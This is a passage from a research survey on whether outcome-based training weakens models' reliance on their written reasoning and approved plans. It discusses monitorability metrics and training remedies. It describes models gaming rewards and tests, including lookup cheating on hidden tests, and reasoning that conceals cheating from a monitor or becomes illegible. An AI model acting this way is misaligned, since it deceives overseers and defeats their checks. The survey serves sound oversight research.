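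Recent work still treats leakage as a problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that newer models, which represent each concept with a richer set of numbers, tend to leak more. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. Its test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the concepts' true values do.

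Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that not all leakage is bad. Real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if nobody has included "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga would allow a leak that makes up for such gaps, as long as correcting the concepts still improves the answers, and proposes training models to answer well when a person has set every concept. That training wouldn't help the model of cats and dogs, because both animals get identical scores once a person has set both concepts. For it to help, the extra information has to reach the second stage by a route that the corrections leave intact. Even then, a user couldn't work out the model's reasons from the concepts alone, though Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this is true of any model with missing concepts, leaky or not.

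### Sub-skills that shrink to single steps

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a system divides its work among sub-skills called options. Each option has one rule for choosing actions and another for when to stop. When an option stops, a separate chooser picks the next one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained all of these together on the task's reward. They specified only the number of options, not what each should do, so training could not pull the options away from assigned jobs. But as training went on, the options tended to stop after fewer steps.

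The training rule explains why. It compares the value *Q* of continuing with option ω in situation *s* with the value *V* of letting the chooser pick again:

*A*(*s*, ω) = *Q*(*s*, ω) − *V*(*s*)

When *A* is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop. If the chooser always picks the most valuable option, *V* equals the highest *Q* available, so *A* can never be positive and training can only make stopping more likely. Bacon and colleagues expected options to get shorter, because an agent can in theory reach the best possible score by choosing every action separately. To counter this, they added 0.01 to *A*.

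*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) turned this fix into a "deliberation cost", a penalty η for each switch. An option then tends to continue unless switching would gain more than η. Without the penalty, the probability of stopping soon rose to 100% in the paper's Atari experiments, so every option lasted a single step. With it, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections. In one version, a penalty of 0.02 raised the score in the game Hero from 2,625 to 20,100, but a penalty of 0.03 gave only 13,490.

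Researchers are still working on how to set the charge. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show that training can't learn it from the reward alone. The system maximizes its reward minus the charges it pays, so if it can adjust the charge, it will reduce it to zero. A penalty for leaving an approved plan would disappear in the same way if training could adjust it. The researchers instead trained the charge separately to match the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative. They compared methods in a small maze:

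| Charge for switching | Average length of an option | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Smaller for options that last longer | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Based on the gap in value | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The method with by far the longest options also took the longest routes, so making an agent stick with an option doesn't ensure that the option is useful. Ammoura and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the options took on distinct meanings.

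### Which lessons apply to written plans

Making an agent follow the steps in order doesn't ensure that it does the work each step describes. Suppose the health department's software makes an agent answer the four approved subquestions in order. The agent could take its verdict from the press release while answering the first, then write the other three answers to fit. The log would list all four steps in order, and the verdict might well be right. As with the concept models, a more revealing test is to correct the answer to one subquestion, such as the one about recording practices, and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

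Missing steps probably have the same effect in an agent's plan. If the plan leaves out something the task needs, training on results favours an executor that does the missing work in another step, perhaps one whose heading describes something different. An auditor who finds unexpected work inside a step should therefore check whether the plan was complete.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to language models. The older modules had to learn their functions during training, with little guidance from the final answer. Language models have already learned what the words of a plan mean before training on results begins.

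Leakage would also take a different form. The wording of the text would carry the extra information, and it has far more room for it than decimal places do. For example, an agent that calls a fall in admissions "modest" or "clear" could be passing on a verdict it had already reached. The closest equivalent to yes-or-no concepts would be to limit each answer to a fixed form, such as a number, but this would also remove details that later steps might need.

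Option collapse depends most on the older design, because it happens only in agents that learn when to end each step. An approved written list already sets where each step ends. The risk is greater for agents such as HiPER, which write their own subgoals and learn when to switch between them.

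## Reliance on stated reasoning before and after outcome training

If training on results makes a model rely less on its written steps, deleting those steps should affect its output less after training than before. Several groups have tested this by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They studied the chain of thought, which the model wrote for itself and nobody approved, so their results are only indirect evidence about approved plans.

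Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues ran one of the most detailed comparisons, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They took models that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained on outcomes, rewarded them only for correct answers, and measured their written reasoning at the start and end of this training.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

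The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is the average difference between the model's answers with part of its reasoning and with all of it. The researchers cut a chain of *T* tokens after the first *k* and make the model answer immediately. They record *p*ₖ, the probability that the model now gives to the answer it reached with the full chain, and compare it with *p*_T, the probability after the full chain. Averaging over every cutting point gives

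CIR = (1/*T*) · Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), for *k* = 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For the probabilities *p* and *q* of a single answer,

JS(*p*, *q*) = H( (*p* + *q*)/2 ) − ( H(*p*) + H(*q*) )/2, where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Take two invented chains of five tokens. In the first, the model has settled on its answer before it starts to write. In the second, it has only a 10% chance of giving that answer until the last token:

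| Tokens kept | First chain: *p*ₖ | First chain: JS | Second chain: *p*ₖ | Second chain: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| All 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0 | | 0.50 |

A model that uses its reasoning can still have a low CIR. If the model had reached its answer at the second token of the second chain and used the other three tokens to check it, the CIR would be 0.62 / 5, or 0.12, even though the model needed the first two tokens.

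The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), assesses whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining text to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. This test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

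Someone who reads a model's reasoning to check a decision needs that reasoning to have both sufficiency and causal importance. A textbook solution that the model writes after it has settled on an answer could have high sufficiency but no causal importance, while private shorthand could have high causal importance but little sufficiency.

### Results on forty puzzles

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Each task had 20,000 training examples. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

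The experiment shows that higher accuracy is a poor sign that models use their reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. Tasks that started with low scores also tended to end with low scores. However, both measures fell on slightly fewer than half the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome training usually makes models stop using their reasoning.

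On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and the point where they crossed. On a task that required changing a grid of numbers in several steps, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a high-level plan without the intermediate grids. For a small sudoku, it only restated the rules and said it would deduce the missing numbers. By the end of training on another number puzzle, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

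The sudoku text is in effect an empty plan, since almost any attempt at the puzzle would fit it. An approved plan that the system supplies as fixed text couldn't shrink like this, although the executor could still learn to ignore it. The risk is greater if the model writes a new plan for each task and is trained only on results, because the plans submitted for approval might then become vaguer.

The pattern varied with the model and the task. A Qwen model half the size ended with low scores on most tasks. The reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter version generally became easier to follow, although its causal importance was still close to zero on some tasks. On the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. That accuracy gain is 45 points, so 50 points isn't a strict threshold. Yu and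 colleagues suggest that the model needed better intermediate steps to solve these problems.

Even an improved chain of reasoning can be wrong. One MATH question asks for the area of a region between two V-shaped lines. The trained model correctly answers 4.5, but its reasoning describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, when it is actually a square standing on one corner. A reader who followed the arithmetic would also get 4.5, so a test of sufficiency would probably not catch the mistake.

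### Training without written reasoning

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of the puzzles without reasoning in writing. To check, they trained separate copies with the same settings but made them answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both measures below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

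This supports the view that outcome training preserves steps that the task requires. On the other tasks, the written reasoning was mostly unnecessary, and some of it had been unimportant even before training. A low score at the end of training therefore doesn't show that reliance has fallen unless the score before training was higher.

Unneeded reasoning can shrink during training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argued that training doesn't systematically delete useless text, but this changes if shorter text happens to earn more reward at first. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models on questions whose long answers no program can check, rewarding them according to the probability they gave to a reference answer. The reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and never recovered. The researchers think an early link between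 short reasoning and high reward may have caused this. When they kept the length stable, the models only matched ordinary supervised training, so there was little sign that the lost text had been useful.

### Worked examples and added rewards

Yu and colleagues then tried to repair the reasoning on eight tasks where both measures had ended close to zero. They collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. After that they applied the same outcome training as before:

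| Worked examples | Causal importance after outcome training | Sufficiency after outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without worked examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures fell during outcome training without the examples but rose with them, even though the reward was the same. They probably rose because the model could now carry out the steps well enough for them to improve its answers. This suggests checking that an executor can do each step of an approved plan competently before training it on results.

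The second remedy needs no worked examples. The researchers added one of the two measures to the reward:

*R* = reward for the answer + β · CIR, or *R* = reward for the answer + α · SR

To save computation, they estimated causal importance from ten cutting points instead of after every token. With α or β set to 1, rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In three more runs with β at 0.8, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended close to the level reached with ordinary outcome training.

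A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, which would make the verifier's two tests almost identical. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and sufficiency still improved.

Causal importance can also increase without the reasoning becoming correct. In one example, a model trained with this reward had to find the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, without showing how it got them, and answered 557. In another, it stated that hexadecimal 2 is 8 in decimal. The reward could also encourage a model to withhold an answer it has already reached until the end of the chain, although the experiment didn't test for this. Other researchers, including Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*,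 have used different training to restore the link between reasoning and output.

### Inserted errors before and after reinforcement learning

The RFEval benchmark, which inserts flawed reasoning into a model's output, gives a less favourable picture of reinforcement learning that follows supervised training. Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. The score is the percentage of cases that met their definition of faithfulness:

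| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites this result as a drop of 10 to 14 points caused by standard reinforcement learning. That figure applies only to reinforcement learning after supervised training, since reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score.

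The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is also less exact than the others, because the two scores cover different sets of questions. Each score includes only cases where the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's own view. For MiMo, these were 54% of all cases after reinforcement learning alone and 72% after both stages.

Some of the fall may come from models getting better at catching errors, which the benchmark can count against them. After both stages of training, MiMo scored 85.8% on legal questions but only 7.1% on mathematics. Han and colleagues think models often correct the inserted error silently in mathematics because they can't finish the calculation otherwise.

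Han and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning gave much better scores than reinforcement learning alone. Better error-catching may also explain this difference, because Yu and colleagues' test removes text without adding an error, so being good at spotting mistakes doesn't lower a model's score. The training recipes also differed, and Han and colleagues had only one model per recipe.

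Rewarding the appearance of step-by-step reasoning probably wouldn't have prevented the fall. Han and colleagues applied a publicly available reward of this kind to outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models. Outputs averaged 0.63 when the reasoning matched the answer and 0.67 when it didn't.

### Better reasoning that matters less

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of image quality, gives clearer evidence that models can rely less on their written reasoning while that reasoning improves. The models look at a picture, write an assessment of its quality, and then score it. Training rewarded scores that agreed with human ratings, either by being close to them or by ranking pairs of pictures in the same order, but it didn't supervise the content of the assessments.

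The researchers then replaced each assessment with one that the same model had written about a different picture. If the score depends on the text, it should now match the human rating of the other picture. The table gives rank correlations for models tested on the kind of images they had trained on, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Model | With its own text | With swapped text: agreement for the picture shown | With swapped text: agreement for the other picture |
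|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, rewarded for close scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, rewarded for close scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, the models' scores followed the text almost completely, even when it described the wrong picture. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models mostly followed the picture. The 32-billion-parameter model still depended more on the text than on the picture, though less than before.

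Deleting the text would not have revealed this change. When the researchers replaced the assessments with filler of the same length, the correlations moved by no more than 0.05, both before and after training. As with the plans in *The Default Trap*, the untrained models did not need the text but would follow a different text if given one.

The trained models may have become better judges of pictures and recognised that the swapped text was wrong. A further test avoids this problem by exchanging texts about the same picture. When the untrained 7B model used assessments from the version rewarded for close scores, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, so training had made the text more useful. But that trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's assessments (0.88) as with its own (0.89). The 32B model fell from 0.82 to 0.66 with the older assessments, which again suggests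 that it relied more on what it wrote.

The same could happen to a planner and executor trained together on results. The plans might improve even as the executor becomes good enough to work without them, and someone who read only the plans would not notice that the executor needed them less.

### Following the change during training

Measuring reliance only at the start and end of training can miss when it is lost. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested checkpoints (saved versions of models) throughout training. The models used latent reasoning, which takes place in hidden states instead of written text. The study shows how success can stop depending on reasoning during training, but the models learned from supervised examples, so it does not show the effect of outcome rewards.

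In one task, the model read statements linking categories and chose which of two categories it could reach from a starting point. The researchers edited a link so that the other category became correct, then checked whether the model changed its answer. They tested 405 such pairs at every checkpoint.

The COCONUT training method begins with written steps and gradually replaces them with hidden states. Between the 11th and 20th passes through the training data, a small model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of originally correct answers that changed with the edited link fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Confusion from the edits alone doesn't explain this drop, because near the end of training the model was still right on 96.8% of edited questions when the edit left the correct answer unchanged, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed it.

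A second method, CODI, uses hidden states from the start, and its models hardly responded to the edits at any stage. Both methods' final models scored low, so testing only at the end would not have shown that the COCONUT model alone had lost its earlier responsiveness to the edits. When Jin and colleagues delayed the switch to fully hidden reasoning, the loss also came later. Supervising the individual steps after the switch reduced the loss.

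The form of the answer also mattered. The researchers trained COCONUT models on two versions of the same grade-school math problems. As training went on, replacing the model's hidden states with noise changed fewer answers when the model had to choose between two options, but more when it had to produce the number itself. Choosing between two options probably leaves more room for shortcuts. If this also applies to agents, training them on a yes-or-no verdict on the low-emission zone would be riskier than training them on a numerical estimate of its effect.

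Researchers could track how much an agent relies on its approved plan in the same way, by repeating the plan-swapping test at each training checkpoint. If the agent's success rate rose while its response to the swap shrank, that would be much stronger evidence that training weakens plan-following than a low response measured only at the end.

### Evidence from larger models

The largest training runs with published measurements of this kind have not shown the decline that some smaller studies found. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the research in *Monitoring Monitorability*, examined two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a test. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments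 and found that it rose early in training, then stayed roughly level.

OpenAI notes that this evidence comes from only two runs, and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability. Its models also differed a good deal across the evaluations. Results were very low on the evaluation that tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

These findings don't directly contradict the smaller studies, because monitorability and reliance can each occur without the other. Suppose the health department's agent writes that it will adopt the press release's verdict, but would have done so without writing anything. An observer could predict the agent's behaviour from text that had no effect on it. In the loan-officer experiment, by contrast, the text often affected the decision, but a reader couldn't tell from it that nationality mattered.

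The tasks may also explain some of the difference. Yu and colleagues trained small models on one kind of puzzle at a time, which makes it easier to learn a shortcut for that puzzle. Frontier models have to learn a wide range of tasks, many of which they probably can't do without intermediate steps. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that altering the reasoning steps does more damage when a task is hard for the model. OpenAI also found that its models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and some of the reasoning chains in Yu and colleagues' study had become extremely short.

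Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning makes models depend on their written steps. They tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and counting how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, the answer changed 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

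The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't test any model both before and after it. They classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved, since its developer had not said how it was trained. The two DeepSeek models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, learned by imitating the outputs of the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

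Tests that remove single sentences can also underestimate how much a model needs its reasoning as a whole. Another model in the study, Kimi-K2.5, answered 96% of the mathematics problems correctly with written reasoning and 2% without it. Yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, perhaps because the other sentences contained enough information to make up for it. An auditor who deletes one step of a plan and sees no change could likewise underestimate how much the agent relies on the plan as a whole.

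### Reasoning that people cannot read

A model can also depend heavily on text that a reader cannot understand. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that some models trained on outcomes, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote passages of random words and mixed scripts before giving a clear final answer. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the models were using the illegible text and that it was not just a leftover from training.

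The result is evidence against the idea that outcome training generally makes written reasoning irrelevant, but it is little help to someone who wants to check the work. The text would strongly affect the answer (high causal importance) without giving a reader enough to verify it (low sufficiency). An approved plan in ordinary English could have a similar problem if the executor did most of its thinking in notes that nobody could follow.

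Some of the illegibility probably arose because the company running DeepSeek-R1 had set up the model badly. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with the same code on a different company's servers. The share of responses with an illegibility score of 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. In the original data, 71% of the most illegible responses had led to wrong answers.

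The original paper's author accepted that this undermined some of its claims, but still thought models got some use out of illegible text. The rerun didn't repeat the test of cutting the reasoning short, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 53% figure. Illegible text can be better for a model than stopping early and still be worse than clear reasoning.

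## Training conditions that slow or speed the loss of reliance

Outcome training weakened reliance in some studies and strengthened it in others. Part of the difference comes from choices developers make, such as what else they reward, which data they use, how much they let the model write, and whether they train planning and execution together. Most experiments on these choices studied the chain of thought. Three studies trained agents to write or follow plans, but nobody had approved those plans.

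### Rewards that conflict

Developers sometimes score the chain of thought as well as the output. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether the combination will make the reasoning harder to monitor. They assume that a reward on the output changes the work a model does, while a reward on the reasoning changes only the words. The outcome then depends on whether text that scores well can also truthfully describe the work that scores well:

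- The rewards are in conflict if it can't. For example, a coding agent can earn a reward for passing tests by cheating, but it loses reward whenever a monitor sees it reason about cheating.
- They are orthogonal if it can. A reward for reasoning in capital letters is harmless, because the agent can admit to cheating in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that also improves the output. A reward for logically sound steps should have this effect.

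The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, in which models tracked a series of coin flips or put a hidden weakness into code. Monitorability fell sharply under the rewards classed as conflicting and stayed high under the others. Models also found conflicting rewards harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier studies applied this kind of pressure and saw no harm. Aligned rewards should improve monitorability, but the experiments showed only that they didn't reduce it.

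The same reasoning applies to an agent's account of how it followed a plan. Suppose the health department's developers reward the agent both for writing that it compared the two cities and for reaching the right verdict. If copying the press release gives the right verdict more often than comparing the cities does, an agent that copied it and honestly said so would lose the first reward. A reward for numbering the four subquestions would not create this conflict, because the agent could number them whichever method it used.

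*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training pressure on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, even if no reward depends directly on that reasoning.

### Varied data and explicit instructions

The choice of training tasks matters even when the reward covers only correct answers and format. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Instruction-following tasks set explicit constraints on the response.

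In most of their tests, the researchers put a hint into a question and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that this monitor catches by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% would score 0.60. The table gives the highest average score each model reached:

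| Training data | 4B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| The first three, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data helped both models. Used alone, this data was less useful for the smaller model, which also became noticeably worse at other tasks. The last row used 1,200 training steps and the others used 800, so extra training may explain some of its lead. The variety of data seemed to matter more as training went on. After the first 300 steps, models trained on all four kinds of data gained another 0.09 on average, while those trained only on mathematics lost 0.04.

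Gains in performance did not reliably predict gains in monitorability. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* also found a weak correlation (0.17) between gains in performance and gains in causal importance.

It's less clear that varied data makes a model rely more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, which is how much weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes. The more monitorable models attended more to the prompt, but often attended less to their reasoning when writing their answers. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability". Because the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends closely to it could mention the hint and score well even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer.

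Attention is only weak evidence of what causes an answer, so the researchers also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. Results on this test rose and fell with monitorability on most tasks for the 4B model, but less consistently for the 1.5B model. Developers can therefore expect varied data to make influences on an agent easier to see, but they would still have to swap the agent's plan to find out whether the agent depends on it more.

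Familiar problems may have the opposite effect, because a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to work it out. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested this by comparing two ways to describe a model's output, one that starts with the reasoning and one that starts with the answer. If the reasoning produces the answer, the description that starts with the reasoning should be simpler. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in simplicity was 4.28 on problems that did not overlap with earlier training data and 0.93 on problems that did. Statistical patterns like these are only indirect evidence of cause, and the two sets of problems may differ in other ways.

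Using very hard problems isn't a good alternative. When Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on hard mathematics problems, its average monitorability was 0.21, compared with 0.39 when they trained it on easy ones. This is probably because the model rarely earned a reward on the hard problems.

### Making information pass through the reasoning

A model can bypass its reasoning because it still sees the prompt while it writes the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried four ways to weaken the prompt's direct influence on the answer. All four change only the calculation that updates the model after each batch, leaving the rewards and the model's attempts the same. One method hides the prompt from the answer during this calculation. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the text of the reasoning contribute directly to the update.

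In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could earn a good score by copying it. Under ordinary outcome training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

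The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning to see which affected the answer more. The ordinary model's answers depended more on the prompt as training went on. With three of the four methods, the answers still depended on the reasoning about as much as on the prompt, or more. This is unusually direct evidence that a change in training can preserve reliance, although the model was very small and the task simple.

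The methods didn't always make the models behave better. When the researchers trained models to repair code and rewarded them for passing visible tests, the models learned to write programs that looked up the expected answers. Under every method, the models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Three of the methods made the models disclose the lookups in their reasoning much more often.

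A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CoT Gradient on ordinary mathematics was as accurate as one trained normally and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning contained that hint about 90% of the time, while the normally trained model's rate fell during training.

Developers could apply this to agents by hiding the user's original question from the executor while calculating its updates, so that it learns to act on the plan. This would work only if the plan contained everything the executor needed, since a plan with no substance would give it almost nothing to learn from.

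Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, instead reward the link between reasoning and output. Their measure estimates mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For each prompt *x*, the model makes 16 attempts, each with reasoning *z* and an output *o*. The score for one attempt is

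score = log π(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log( average of π(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*) over all 16 reasoning texts *z*ₖ )

In a smaller example with four attempts, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is then 0.3, and the score is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the output is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the score is zero, as it would be for vestigial reasoning. The researchers also adjust the score for the output's length and cap the reward.

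Researchers tested how training affects the link between a model's reasoning and its output in three settings where the model could earn the task reward by cheating: programming, hard mathematics, and translating theorems into Lean. In mathematics and Lean, the link weakened under the task reward alone. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't explain this weakening, because in that framework a conflict arises only when there is a reward on the reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, the link was weaker in all three settings than under the task reward alone.

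Adding the mutual-information reward kept the monitor more accurate. It also prevented cheating in mathematics, reversed it in programming and reduced it in Lean. Another model rated how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Setting | Task reward | Task and monitor rewards | With mutual information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
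| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

The mutual-information reward helped less when the other rewards directly conflicted. In another experiment, a 7B model earned reward for solving equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Even with the mutual-information reward, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the reasoning, but giving it better instructions almost fully restored its accuracy.

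A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told a 120-billion-parameter model how the score worked and how to exploit it. The model repeated its answers more often, but a judge model flagged deliberate attempts to exploit the score in only about 1% of cases.

Adding a second reward doesn't always work as well. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a reward for faithful reasoning and one for correct answers seemed to cancel each other out when added together, and the model learned little.

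To protect an approved plan with the mutual-information reward, developers would have to train with several acceptable plans for each task, so that the score could reflect whether the executor's actions differ between them. If all 16 attempts use the same plan, the average in the formula equals the probability after that plan, and the score is zero whether or not the executor follows the plan.

### Length limits and drift penalties

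Pressure to write less could make a model leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They compared a hard limit that cut off long responses, a target length stated in the prompt, and a bonus for responses shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

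To measure faithfulness, they checked how much a model's reasoning about one case helped other models predict its answer to a similar case. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and *b* their accuracy with it, the score is

faithfulness = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Predictors who were right 80% of the time without the reasoning and 86% with it would give a score of 30%.

Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method, more because the models had become less consistent than because text was missing. The models gave different answers when asked the same question again, which no explanation could have predicted. Across the 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

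Before training with a target length, one of the models based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level. After training, it still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness on this task from 76.7% to 11.8%. In another case, a model's reasoning became 65% shorter and its faithfulness rose slightly, from 29.8% to 33.1%.

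For someone auditing a plan, inconsistency could look like lost reliance, which is another reason to run each plan several times.

Monitorability held up better, dropping only when the reasoning became much shorter. Xiong and colleagues found that their 1.5B model was easier to monitor after training with a 4,096-token limit (0.36) than with an 8,192-token limit (0.29). In Google DeepMind's coin-flip task, however, a length penalty left the model too little room to record each flip clearly, and monitorability fell. Length limits are probably safe as long as the model has room for the steps the task needs, so developers should allow more room for a long approved plan.

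Developers can also penalize a model for drifting away from its starting version. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a choice between two options, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

final odds = starting odds × exp( gap in reward / β )

In the earlier worked example, the agent took a shortcut on 10% of attempts and gained 0.10 in average reward by doing so. Its use of the shortcut would settle at 23% of attempts with β at 0.10, 45% with β at 0.05, and 94% with β at 0.02.

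A strong drift penalty therefore limits how far the agent abandons its plan, whereas too small a bonus for following the plan only delays the abandonment. But the penalty preserves whatever habits the model started with, so it helps only if the starting model followed plans. This calculation is simplified because in practice the penalty covers every token the model writes, so its strength also depends on how unusual the shortcut's wording and actions are for the starting model.

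### Training planning and execution separately

When a planner and an executor learn from the same final reward, their roles can become less distinct, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' two-agent system. Training them in separate stages might prevent this. In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried staged training with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web.

An agent's first step can strongly affect whether it succeeds. Before training, the researchers held the first step fixed and let the agent attempt the rest of the task eight times. Its success rate was 24% to 31% lower after an incorrect first step than after a correct one, depending on the benchmark.

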